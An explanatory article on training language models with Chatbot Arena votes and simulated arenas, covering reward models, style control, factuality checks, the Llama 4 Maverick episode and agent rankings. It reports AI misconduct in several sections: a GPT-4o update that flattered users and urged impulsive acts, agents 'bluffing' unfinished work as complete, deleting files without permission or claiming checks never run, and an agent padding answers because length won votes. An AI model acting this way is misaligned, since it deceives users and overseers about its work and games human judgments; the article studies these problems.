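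In January 2025 the team used P2L to build routers, programs that send each prompt to the model most likely to win, and entered them in Arena. The best router scored 1389, 25 points more than the strongest single model it could choose. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would win about 54% of battles against that model. On LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest router chose from a smaller group of models and practically tied with the best of them, scoring 59.3 to that model's 59.2.

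P2L can show a developer where a model is weak. For example, it rated OpenAI's o1-mini well above GPT-4o on arithmetic and well below it on suspenseful horror stories. It can't replace a reward model in training, because it doesn't measure the quality of individual answers.

### Recipes that use arena data

NVIDIA is one of the few developers that publish their post-training in enough detail to show how they used arena data. It used LMSYS prompts for SFT and trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on HelpSteer3 (a public preference dataset), a "commercially-friendly subset" of the 140,000 arena battles, and synthetic safety examples. The subset probably leaves out answers from companies that restrict how others use their models' output.

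This reward model is generative, meaning it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA built it from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The reward model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Arena votes don't include these scores, so NVIDIA must have converted the votes somehow. NVIDIA also showed the reward model every pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favour either position.

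NVIDIA then trained the target model on the same prompts, with 16 new answers to each one. The reward model, which had learned from the arena votes, compared each answer only with its two neighbours in a circle. This took 16 comparisons per prompt, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer's reward was the average of its two scores, adjusted to favour shorter answers and reasoning. Because NVIDIA mixed the votes with two other datasets, the votes' contribution can't be measured from the finished model's test results.

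*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA recipe, reuses the same data, including the arena subset, but compares all pairs of answers to a prompt. By October 2026, NVIDIA had changed the comparison again in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, which adds newly collected preference data and compares each of the target model's answers with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B.

Chang and colleagues at Amazon considered arena data as a source of prompts for the last stage of their recipe, reinforcement learning against a reward model. They compared it with HelpSteer3 and with HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic. The arena answers were by far the longest. Chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624, while in HH-RLHF both averaged under 80. The team chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and used neither the answers nor the labels. The failed trials they describe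 used unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, HelpSteer3, and prompts about following instructions or using tools, so those trials give no evidence that arena prompts would have worked badly.

The team also decided against DPO because it wanted to apply the reward to the model's own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. It took its reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million public ones. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. Liu and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark of arena votes built by Frick, Li and colleagues, and the version that Amazon chose scored 70.6%.

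This last stage raised the score of Amazon's model from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative writing prompts. The benchmark's prompts come from Arena, and a model judge decides whether each answer beats one from an older GPT-4. The stage's training data contained no arena prompts or votes, although the team tracked the reward on Arena-Hard v2 prompts during the run.

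## Does training on arena data make a model better in general?

NVIDIA's recipes don't isolate the effect of arena data. Singh and colleagues tested that effect in a small experiment, changing only the share of arena data.

The experiment fine-tuned one base model three times, using a 7-billion-parameter model that Cohere uses for its Command models. Each run used roughly 166,000 examples, in about 1,300 steps of 128. Arena battles supplied none of the examples in the first run, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's private supervised fine-tuning data, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

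Each model then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant of similar size from Meta. To check general ability, the researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
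| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The abstract reports a relative gain of up to 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%. That figure depends heavily on the low starting point. A model that rose from 50% to 76% would gain about as many percentage points, but its relative gain would be only 52%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model without arena data trailed Llama by 205 rating points. Training on the first 30% of the arena data closed three quarters of that gap, to 51 points, and the model trained on 70% was level with Llama.

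### Is the gain narrow?

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are "highly specific" to Arena and may be overfitting, because MMLU scores did not rise along with Arena-Hard scores. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the gains generalize. It measures knowledge, which a model acquires mostly before post-training, so a short round of fine-tuning would probably leave the score near 66% whatever the data. A model could become much better at explaining a tax form to a worried user without scoring higher on MMLU.

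The 30% model scored lowest on MMLU and the 70% model recovered most of the loss, so these scores don't show a steady decline either. Singh and colleagues describe a slight decline in the main text but call the scores "very similar" in the appendix. The appendix's description is safer, because one run per mixture isn't enough to distinguish a two-point difference from ordinary variation between training runs.

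Open requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test, as would mathematics and code, since the arena examples replaced examples of both. The researchers don't report results on any of these.

Singh and colleagues also don't specify which answers the models were trained on, describing the arena portion of the data only as samples from Arena battles. If they kept only the winning answers, the votes helped select the training data. If they used both answers from each battle, the votes had no effect, and the small model learned to imitate the larger models that wrote many of the answers. The experiment therefore supports a claim about training on arena conversations, but not about training on votes.

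The researchers also did not compare arena data with other chatbot conversations. If Cohere's own mixture contained few open-ended requests, any good collection of them might have produced much of the gain. A fourth run, with 70% of its examples from a source such as WildChat, would have helped settle this.

Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, since they did not tune the training and some companies may have five to ten times as much arena data. But those companies also start from better models, and a model that has already learned from millions of conversations has less to gain from another hundred thousand than one that wins 23.5% of its battles with Llama.

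### Arena's objection

Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge, with no human votes, and so could not support a claim about gains on the live platform. The objection is fair for any estimate of how many places a developer could gain on the leaderboard, because Arena's voters never judged the three models. In the abstract, however, Singh and colleagues link the 112% figure to Arena-Hard, and they kept that wording in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

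The researchers defend their test by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking of models and Arena's own. Arena's researchers published Arena-Hard, so they would find it hard to dismiss it as unrelated to their platform. But a high correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a new kind of training will raise both scores equally.

*CHARM* gives an example of such a failure on AlpacaEval, another test with a model judge, whose ranking has a 98% correlation with Arena's. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model further trained on preference pairs, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. On Arena the order was reversed, with GPT-4o at 1285 points and the small model at 1216, so GPT-4o should win about 60% of their battles. AlpacaEval's judge had greatly overrated the preference-trained model. Arena-Hard could likewise exaggerate the gain in Singh and colleagues'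 experiment, though a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is large enough that voters would probably have noticed some improvement.

### How much do repeated prompts explain?

A model could also gain by memorising answers to questions that users ask again. Singh and colleagues looked for repeats in 197,217 single-turn conversations from Cohere's logs. They found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts returned word for word in January. The share rose to 9% when they included near-copies, meaning prompts whose numerical representations were almost identical.

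Repetition within a month was more common. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts in a month by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Some of these duplicates may come from visitors who send the same question to several pairs of models to see more answers.

Suppose a model wins half its battles on new prompts but, because of earlier practice, wins every battle on the 7.3% of prompts that are exact repeats. Its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 53.7%, which adds about 25 points to its leaderboard score. This is an extreme case, since many repeated requests have no single right answer to memorise. If practice raised the win rate on repeats only to 60%, the gain would be about 5 points. The top two models on Arena were 7 points apart in November 2026, so even the smaller gain could matter.

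Repeated prompts at this rate can't explain most of the gain in the experiment. If 9% of Arena-Hard's prompts had appeared in training and the model had won on all of them, its win rate would have risen from 23.5% to about 30%. The true overlap could be higher, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena and the researchers don't mention removing them from the training data. A simple text search could have measured the overlap.

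Apart from the repeats, the mix of prompts changes over time. In Singh and colleagues' data, the share in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Even if no question repeats, a developer with last month's prompts can prepare for this month's languages and topics better than one with a public file from 2023, so unequal access to recent data matters more than the repeats alone suggest.

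Arena's requests also differ from those in other settings. Singh and colleagues note that the first public release of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The platform limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so a model could do well there without being tested on long documents such as contracts.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much models gain from practising the task a benchmark tests, rather than from memorising its answers. Examples of such practice include adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining data and choosing the pretraining mixture that raises benchmark scores. They show that this can badly distort comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating.

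They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and the amount of text it had read, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

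The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the newer models' apparent lead had come mostly from earlier training on similar material.

To check this explanation, the researchers deliberately created the same kind of gap. They gave copies of older models practice, and the copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones. Giving both groups more practice removed the difference. The researchers also took two tests on which newer models had shown no clear advantage, and the advantage appeared when they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain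 this, because only the format of the questions had changed.

Whether training on old Arena battles counts as an improvement depends on what the score is used to judge. If training on similar requests makes a model's advice clearer and more specific, the Arena visitor who wanted five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs gets a better assistant, however the developer achieved that. But the higher score misleads a company that takes it as evidence that the model can find a bug in a 200-file program. It also misleads a researcher who credits the model's design, when a rival model with the same training would have scored as well.

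Dominguez-Olmedo takes a similar view of Arena. He says a high score means that Arena's users like the model, and that inferring more from it is risky. He adds that letting everyone train for a benchmark has the useful side effect of making people ask how much they care about what it measures.

The 2024 paper's remedy is to give every model the same extra training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274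 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore reflects how well each model had been trained for each one. A model that leads on Arena but not elsewhere may have had more training for Arena. But the benchmarks studied consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to open conversation with the largest models. The remedy would also be hard to apply to Arena, because it would require fine-tuning every company's private model on the same battles, most of which Arena hasn't published. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains the right way to find out how a finished model performs without further training.

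### Ten models trained on their own battles

To test directly whether arena training helps in general, researchers would train models on votes, then have new voters judge them and measure their performance on unrelated work. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in October. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People at a conference and online then compared the resulting assistants in a small blind arena.

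Each agent then received the records of its own model's battles (213 to 276 per model), including the votes and both answers, and had three more days to improve the model. The models then entered a second arena and were tested again on the same 20 benchmarks. NVIDIA's assistant, built from the same base model, took part in both arenas as a fixed point of comparison.

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in the human ratings, after a correction for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points. On 12 of the benchmarks, the median gain was only 2 points on a scale where the base model is at 0 and NVIDIA's assistant is at 100.

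The two measures diverged widely for some models. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points with voters and 4 on the benchmark scale. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, which helped with voters because they had disliked its very short replies. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on the benchmark scale. Much of that loss came from formatting, because most of its answers to one science test no longer ended with the line that the scoring program looks for. A person wouldn't mind this, but a company whose software reads the model's output might. The same model gave much more help with harmful requests than before, while three others gave less.

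Gains were largest on benchmarks that resemble an arena. The median change was 6 points on a test of longer conversations, 5 on following instructions and 4 on Arena-Hard. Scores fell by 4 points on scientific programming and by 2 or 3 on two tests of knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect if the second round of training mostly made the models better at conversation. But the changes are small, and some may be due to chance.

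Across the ten models, the correlation between the change in human ratings and the change in benchmark progress was −0.19. That is too weak to suggest that gains with voters weakened other abilities. With ten models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a moderate positive link is also possible.

The human ratings are uncertain. The second arena's ratings rest on 1,096 votes, or about 200 battles per model. A formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a standard error of about 25 points for a score from 200 even battles, which is nearly as large as the median gain. Because all ten comparisons use NVIDIA's assistant, a chance error in its rating in either arena would shift all ten results in the same direction. This makes the count of eight out of ten weaker evidence than it appears, though such errors are too small to explain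 the 172-point gain.

Huang and colleagues also point out that they didn't isolate the effect of the votes. The agents had extra time and computing power and could use any other data they liked, and no agent got the three days without the battles for comparison. A few hundred battles are far too few to teach a model much directly. The agents used them partly to look for faults such as unfinished answers, needless refusals and repetition, then changed their training data and instructions to fix them. Some of this was ordinary product improvement, but one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and made its model write more.

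### Training a reward model on votes or on scores

Developers can also use arena data to train a reward model. If the reward model learns something that applies only to the arena, this affects every model later trained with it. *CHARM* compares training a reward model on individual votes with training it on the Arena scores that summarise them.

The method starts from the kind of error that made Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO look better than GPT-4o. Five popular reward models made similar mistakes, giving some models' answers higher rewards than the models' Arena scores could justify. To correct a reward model, the researchers paired the overrated Gemma model, which had an Arena score of 1216, with GPT-4o-mini, which had 1273. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Gemma should win 42% of their battles. The researchers measured the error as follows:

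mismatch = |predicted win rate − expected win rate| / max(expected win rate, 1 − expected win rate)

For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the mismatch was 0.639, which means the reward model had Gemma winning about 79% of the time.

Both models then answered 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The researchers looked for a single number, Δ, that would lower Gemma's average win rate to 42% when added to all its rewards. For example, if Δ were −1 and the rewards for a prompt were 1.2 for Gemma's answer and 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini's, Gemma's would fall to 0.2 and GPT-4o-mini's answer would be labelled "chosen" instead. They then trained the reward model on the relabelled pairs.

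The correction cut the mismatch from 0.639 to 0.03. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers when the difference is subtle, Skywork's average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and its chat accuracy from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same pairs with the original labels raised the average only to 70.0%, so the extra data alone did little. The benefit depended on how biased a reward model was initially. The average gain across all five reward models was 0.74 points, and the model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse.

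Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved slightly on a test outside Arena after DPO training on labels from the corrected reward model. The test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows precise instructions. By the more lenient of two scoring methods, the model followed 74.5% of them, up from 72.1% before training. Labels from the uncorrected reward model raised this only to 72.3%. By the stricter method, the corrected labels added about one point.

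A single offset lowers the reward for everything Gemma writes, so the reward model can learn to penalize Gemma's harmless traits along with its real faults. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. The mismatch also varied by topic, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. With a separate offset for each of six topics, the RM-Bench average rose to 72.3%.

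Training directly on votes had the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned the original Skywork model for one pass on the public set of 55,000 Arena battles, and its RM-Bench average fell from 69.9% to 60.4%. Accuracy dropped by 12 points on chat and 24 on safety but barely changed on mathematics and code. The mismatch fell only to 0.459, so the reward model still predicted that Gemma would win about 69% of its battles with GPT-4o-mini instead of 42%.

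It is not surprising that the bias survived, because the 55,000 battles contain too few examples from small research models like this one. A model's Arena score, by contrast, can draw on every vote the model has received and, through shared opponents, on votes between other models. The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss. The researchers took Skywork, which had been trained on carefully selected pairs, and trained it further on single, quick judgments that often had little to do with the subtle differences in RM-Bench. They tried only one reward model and one training setup, so a lower learning rate or a mixture with other preference data, as in NVIDIA's recipe, might have avoided much of the fall.

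## What faults do human votes pass on to a model?

A voter can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but needs knowledge or several minutes of checking to find a false statement in it. Visible qualities therefore influence almost every vote, while an error affects a vote only if the voter notices it. Model judges share some of these weaknesses.

Suppose Model A gave the visitor who wanted fewer bugs five suggestions under bold headings, one of them a compiler option that doesn't exist. Model B gave five sound suggestions in plain paragraphs and admitted that one of them depends on the programming language. The visitor votes for A. The resulting preference pair favours headings, length and certainty as well as the invented option. That option may never come up again, but thousands of other pairs contain headings, so training mostly strengthens the target model's tendency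 to use headings. The model also doesn't learn from this pair that inventing options is a fault. Votes can reward agreement too. Only the visitor judges the battle, and one who thinks that software tests waste time may well prefer the answer that says so.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose voters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to their votes will score the longer answer log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. Under the training objective that PPO and DPO share, the optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If β is 0.1, the 0.2 advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^2, or about 7.4. A target model that wrote the longer version half the time before training would then write it 88% of the time.

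Voters seem to be influenced by how an answer is presented. In *Chatbot Arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 battles from Arena's 140,000-battle release without using the meaning of the answers. The 11 features used included word count, bullet points, and scores for flattery and hedging. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.656, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Some of this influence is legitimate, because an answer sometimes has good reason to be longer.

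### Style control

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to separate presentation from content in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression. These were the length of an answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they computed the relative difference between the two answers:

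z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the sum keeps the comparison sensible. A gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where z is 0.02 in size, but it matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40, where z is 0.33. Each feature then gets its own weight, γ, alongside the models' strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

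The program estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the program attributes the extra wins to length.

Suppose the weight for length were 0.8 and two equally good models differed only in that one always wrote 600 tokens and the other 200. Then z would be 0.5, the length term would add 0.4, and the wordier model would win 60% of the battles between them. The ordinary ranking would put it 70 points ahead. Style control would give the two models the same score, provided that battles with other models gave a good estimate of the weight.

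In the real data, length had by far the largest weight and the three formatting features had small ones. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The correction for length can be too large. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational, since nobody assigned the lengths at random. On a reasoning question, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better, so the regression may attribute to length some of what voters liked about the reasoning and lower the score of a model that explains its steps. The researchers hoped to run randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

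Other arenas use the same technique. The regression in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) includes length, formatting and loading time. If a voter rejects an answer partly because it arrived slowly, training on that preference pair penalizes the text for a delay caused by the server.

Style control adjusts the models' scores but leaves each battle's winner unchanged, so a developer who trains on the data gets the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels as before. A style weight is an average over many battles, so a developer can use it to learn that length generally helps, but not whether length decided a particular vote. Dropping every pair in which the longer answer won would also remove many answers that won by being more thorough.

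A developer could use this idea by adding a separate term for length when fitting a reward model to the votes, then leaving that term out when scoring new answers. NVIDIA's adjustment in favour of shorter answers has a similar purpose. Neither would help with the invented compiler option, because a false statement can have any length or format.

### Do voters notice false statements?

Arena measured this problem on a large scale in July 2026, when it introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. A program splits the answers from randomly chosen battles into individual claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena has checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles, and 700,000 from web search battles.

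In text battles, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers. In 76% of the battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim that the voter could misjudge.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the ranking gave more weight to accuracy. Scores from votes have risen over time for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

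These trends show that a developer can climb the ranking for a year without making its models more truthful. They don't prove that training on votes made any model less accurate, because developers change many things between versions. The correlation is weak partly because voters rightly dislike a model that refuses to answer, even though it makes no false claims.

For that reason, Arena's combined ranking keeps the votes. It gives each model a single score fitted to both the votes and the accuracy verdicts, with accuracy counting for 25% by default. On accuracy, an answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. Users have to switch this ranking on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

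A factual check applies to a particular battle, unlike a style weight. A developer with the battle's text could use the check to remove pairs in which the chosen answer contains more false claims than the rejected one. The checks would need to be accurate, and they would cover only claims with evidence on the web.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In the launch announcement, Meta advertised a second-place LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

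Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently from the one on LMArena. On 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, promised to test the downloadable version and announced changes to its leaderboard policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

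*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the Llama 4 variant's answers in the published battles were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

With style control, the variant fell only from second place to fifth, so it kept most of its advantage over the version that Meta released. The variant may have been better at conversation. It may also have won votes through qualities that aren't on the regression's fixed list of style features, such as emoticons or an enthusiastic tone.

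Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't forbid customised versions at the time and that the variant's name included "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the uneven quality users saw came from early problems with running the model, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

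The case shows what a developer produced when it optimised a model for human preference, but not what training on arena votes does, because Meta didn't publish how it customised the variant. Meta also had many chances to learn what voters liked, through the 27 private variants that the audit of Arena's data attributed to it. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argues that letting a company test many versions and publish only the best encourages this kind of tuning. He asks for each top score to carry a footnote giving the number of versions the company tried and their results.

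### The GPT-4o rollback

Later the same month, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model agree with users too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the updated model had tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

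The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift worse. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

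Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The company later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

The signal came from feedback in the product, not from arena votes. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, while an arena vote compares two, which gives a less flattering answer at least some chance to win. ChatGPT users may also be in a long personal conversation, while an arena visitor usually votes after a single prompt. But in both cases, the person being flattered judges the answer.

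*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) shows why this is a problem. The researchers found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They then had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

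Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. If they had been voting in an arena, the answer that left them worse at handling the conflict would have become the "chosen" one. Most arena prompts are not about personal quarrels, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy arena data contains. It does show that people can't be relied on to recognise and reject an answer that merely tells them what they want to hear.

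### Who votes, and what they ask

The website is open to anyone, but its visitors are self-selected. In their founding paper, Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and Willison likewise calls the voters "model enthusiasts". The group must be broader now that the site is so much larger, but its members still chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots.

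Willison had reason to doubt that voters shared his taste, because the model he used every day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked 20th on the leaderboard in April 2025. That month it ranked first by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay to use many companies' models. These customers had to use the model's output, and they chose differently from the people who read two answers and voted. OpenRouter's figures have their own bias, though, since a single large customer can shift them and price affects every choice.

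Prompts also determine what a model can learn. In a 2024 presentation, Chiang and colleagues counted 280,000 votes on coding out of 1.5 million, or 19%. Such data gives a reward model many examples about programming and few about, say, tenancy law. The model will still score an answer about tenancy law with no sign of uncertainty, perhaps based mainly on the layout that won votes on other topics.

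Since March 2026, Arena has widened its range of prompts by converting 10% of its single-model chats into battles, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes. In May it began counting the votes from those battles. The prompts are longer and harder than usual, with more coding and more detailed instructions, and they come from people who were using the site to get something done.

The new votes also have two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected both as it does for style, by adding features to the Bradley-Terry regression, which corrects the scores but leaves the pairs unchanged. The preference for the left should do limited harm in training if each model appears equally often on both sides, because it then acts as random noise. The preference for a familiar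 company is worse, because it can teach a reward model to score an answer higher when it sounds like the previous one.

### False votes

Some people vote dishonestly, for instance to promote a company's model, and a ranking can be very sensitive to this. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that changing a handful of carefully selected votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace the top model. Random changes on a similar scale barely affected the order.

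The result partly reflects how close the leading models were. Reversing the order of two models by more than their margins of error took many more changes on average. The result also comes from a fixed public file, not from the live site, which has defences against abuse.

A handful of false votes among 50,000 pairs hardly affects training. A sustained campaign would do more harm, because its votes would all favour the same company's way of writing and would not cancel out. Developers would struggle to find these votes afterwards, because a vote for the worse answer looks the same whether the voter was dishonest, careless or had different taste, and most voters cast too few votes to reveal a pattern. Arena can look for suspicious activity on its own servers, but developers who download the data have to rely on those checks.

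### What Arena measures besides votes

Votes become less useful as the work gets longer. A visitor can compare two short lists of suggestions, but not two programs of a thousand lines each. Arena therefore launched a separate ranking in June 2026 for agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to carry out whole tasks. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks.

The ranking initially used five signals from each session:

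- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena assigns a model at random in each session and compares the models' average results. Random assignment keeps a model from scoring well merely because it attracts easier tasks or friendlier users.

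The first two signals, unlike the last two, depend on someone's opinion of the agent, and a user can praise a program with a hidden bug as easily as vote for an answer with a hidden error. Arena noticed a related failure in its own data, which it calls bluffing, where an agent leaves part of the job undone and presents the result as complete.

New measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. Arena's original signal for corrections counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that got everything right the first time therefore earned no credit, while making more mistakes gave it more chances to earn some. Training a model to raise this score could have made the model worse. In September 2026, Arena began counting every turn it can judge, including those that need no correction.

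On 8 October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index, which looks for three kinds of misconduct in agents' sessions, listed in Arena's *Product Changelog*: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. According to Arena, the first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never run. Such a false claim is likely to please a user who doesn't investigate, so votes and praise may reward behaviour that the index counts as a failure.

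In October 2026, Arena described a method for training image models that combines 5 million votes with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. AutoEvals, which Arena introduced in July, depends more heavily on votes. It ranks models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, so no person has to read the new answers. If those reward models have learned voters' preference for long or confident answers, that preference will affect every score they give.

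## How does a simulated arena produce training data?

To run a simulated arena, a developer has several models answer a set of prompts and uses a model to judge which answer is better. Unlike in a public arena, the developer doesn't have to wait for people to ask questions and vote. The developer also chooses the prompts and the competitors, and can include the target model in every battle. The results show which requests the target model handles worse than its opponents.

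### A forerunner: GPT-4 ranks seven answers

In 2023, researchers at Berkeley built a large preference dataset called Nectar without human voters. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it contains 183,000 chat prompts with seven answers each, from models including GPT-4. GPT-4 also ranked the answers. A ranking of seven answers contains 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, so the dataset holds 3.8 million comparisons. That is more than ten times the number of public arena battles with both text and votes.

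However, these comparisons are not independent. If GPT-4 mistakenly ranks the worst of seven answers first, it misjudges all six pairs that include that answer.

*Starling-LM-7B-alpha* describes a model that Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained on Nectar with a reward model and reinforcement learning. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a small open chatbot. Starling scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a short conversation test, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. But GPT-4 both ranked the training data and graded this test, so the score partly reflects how well Starling had learned GPT-4's preferences.

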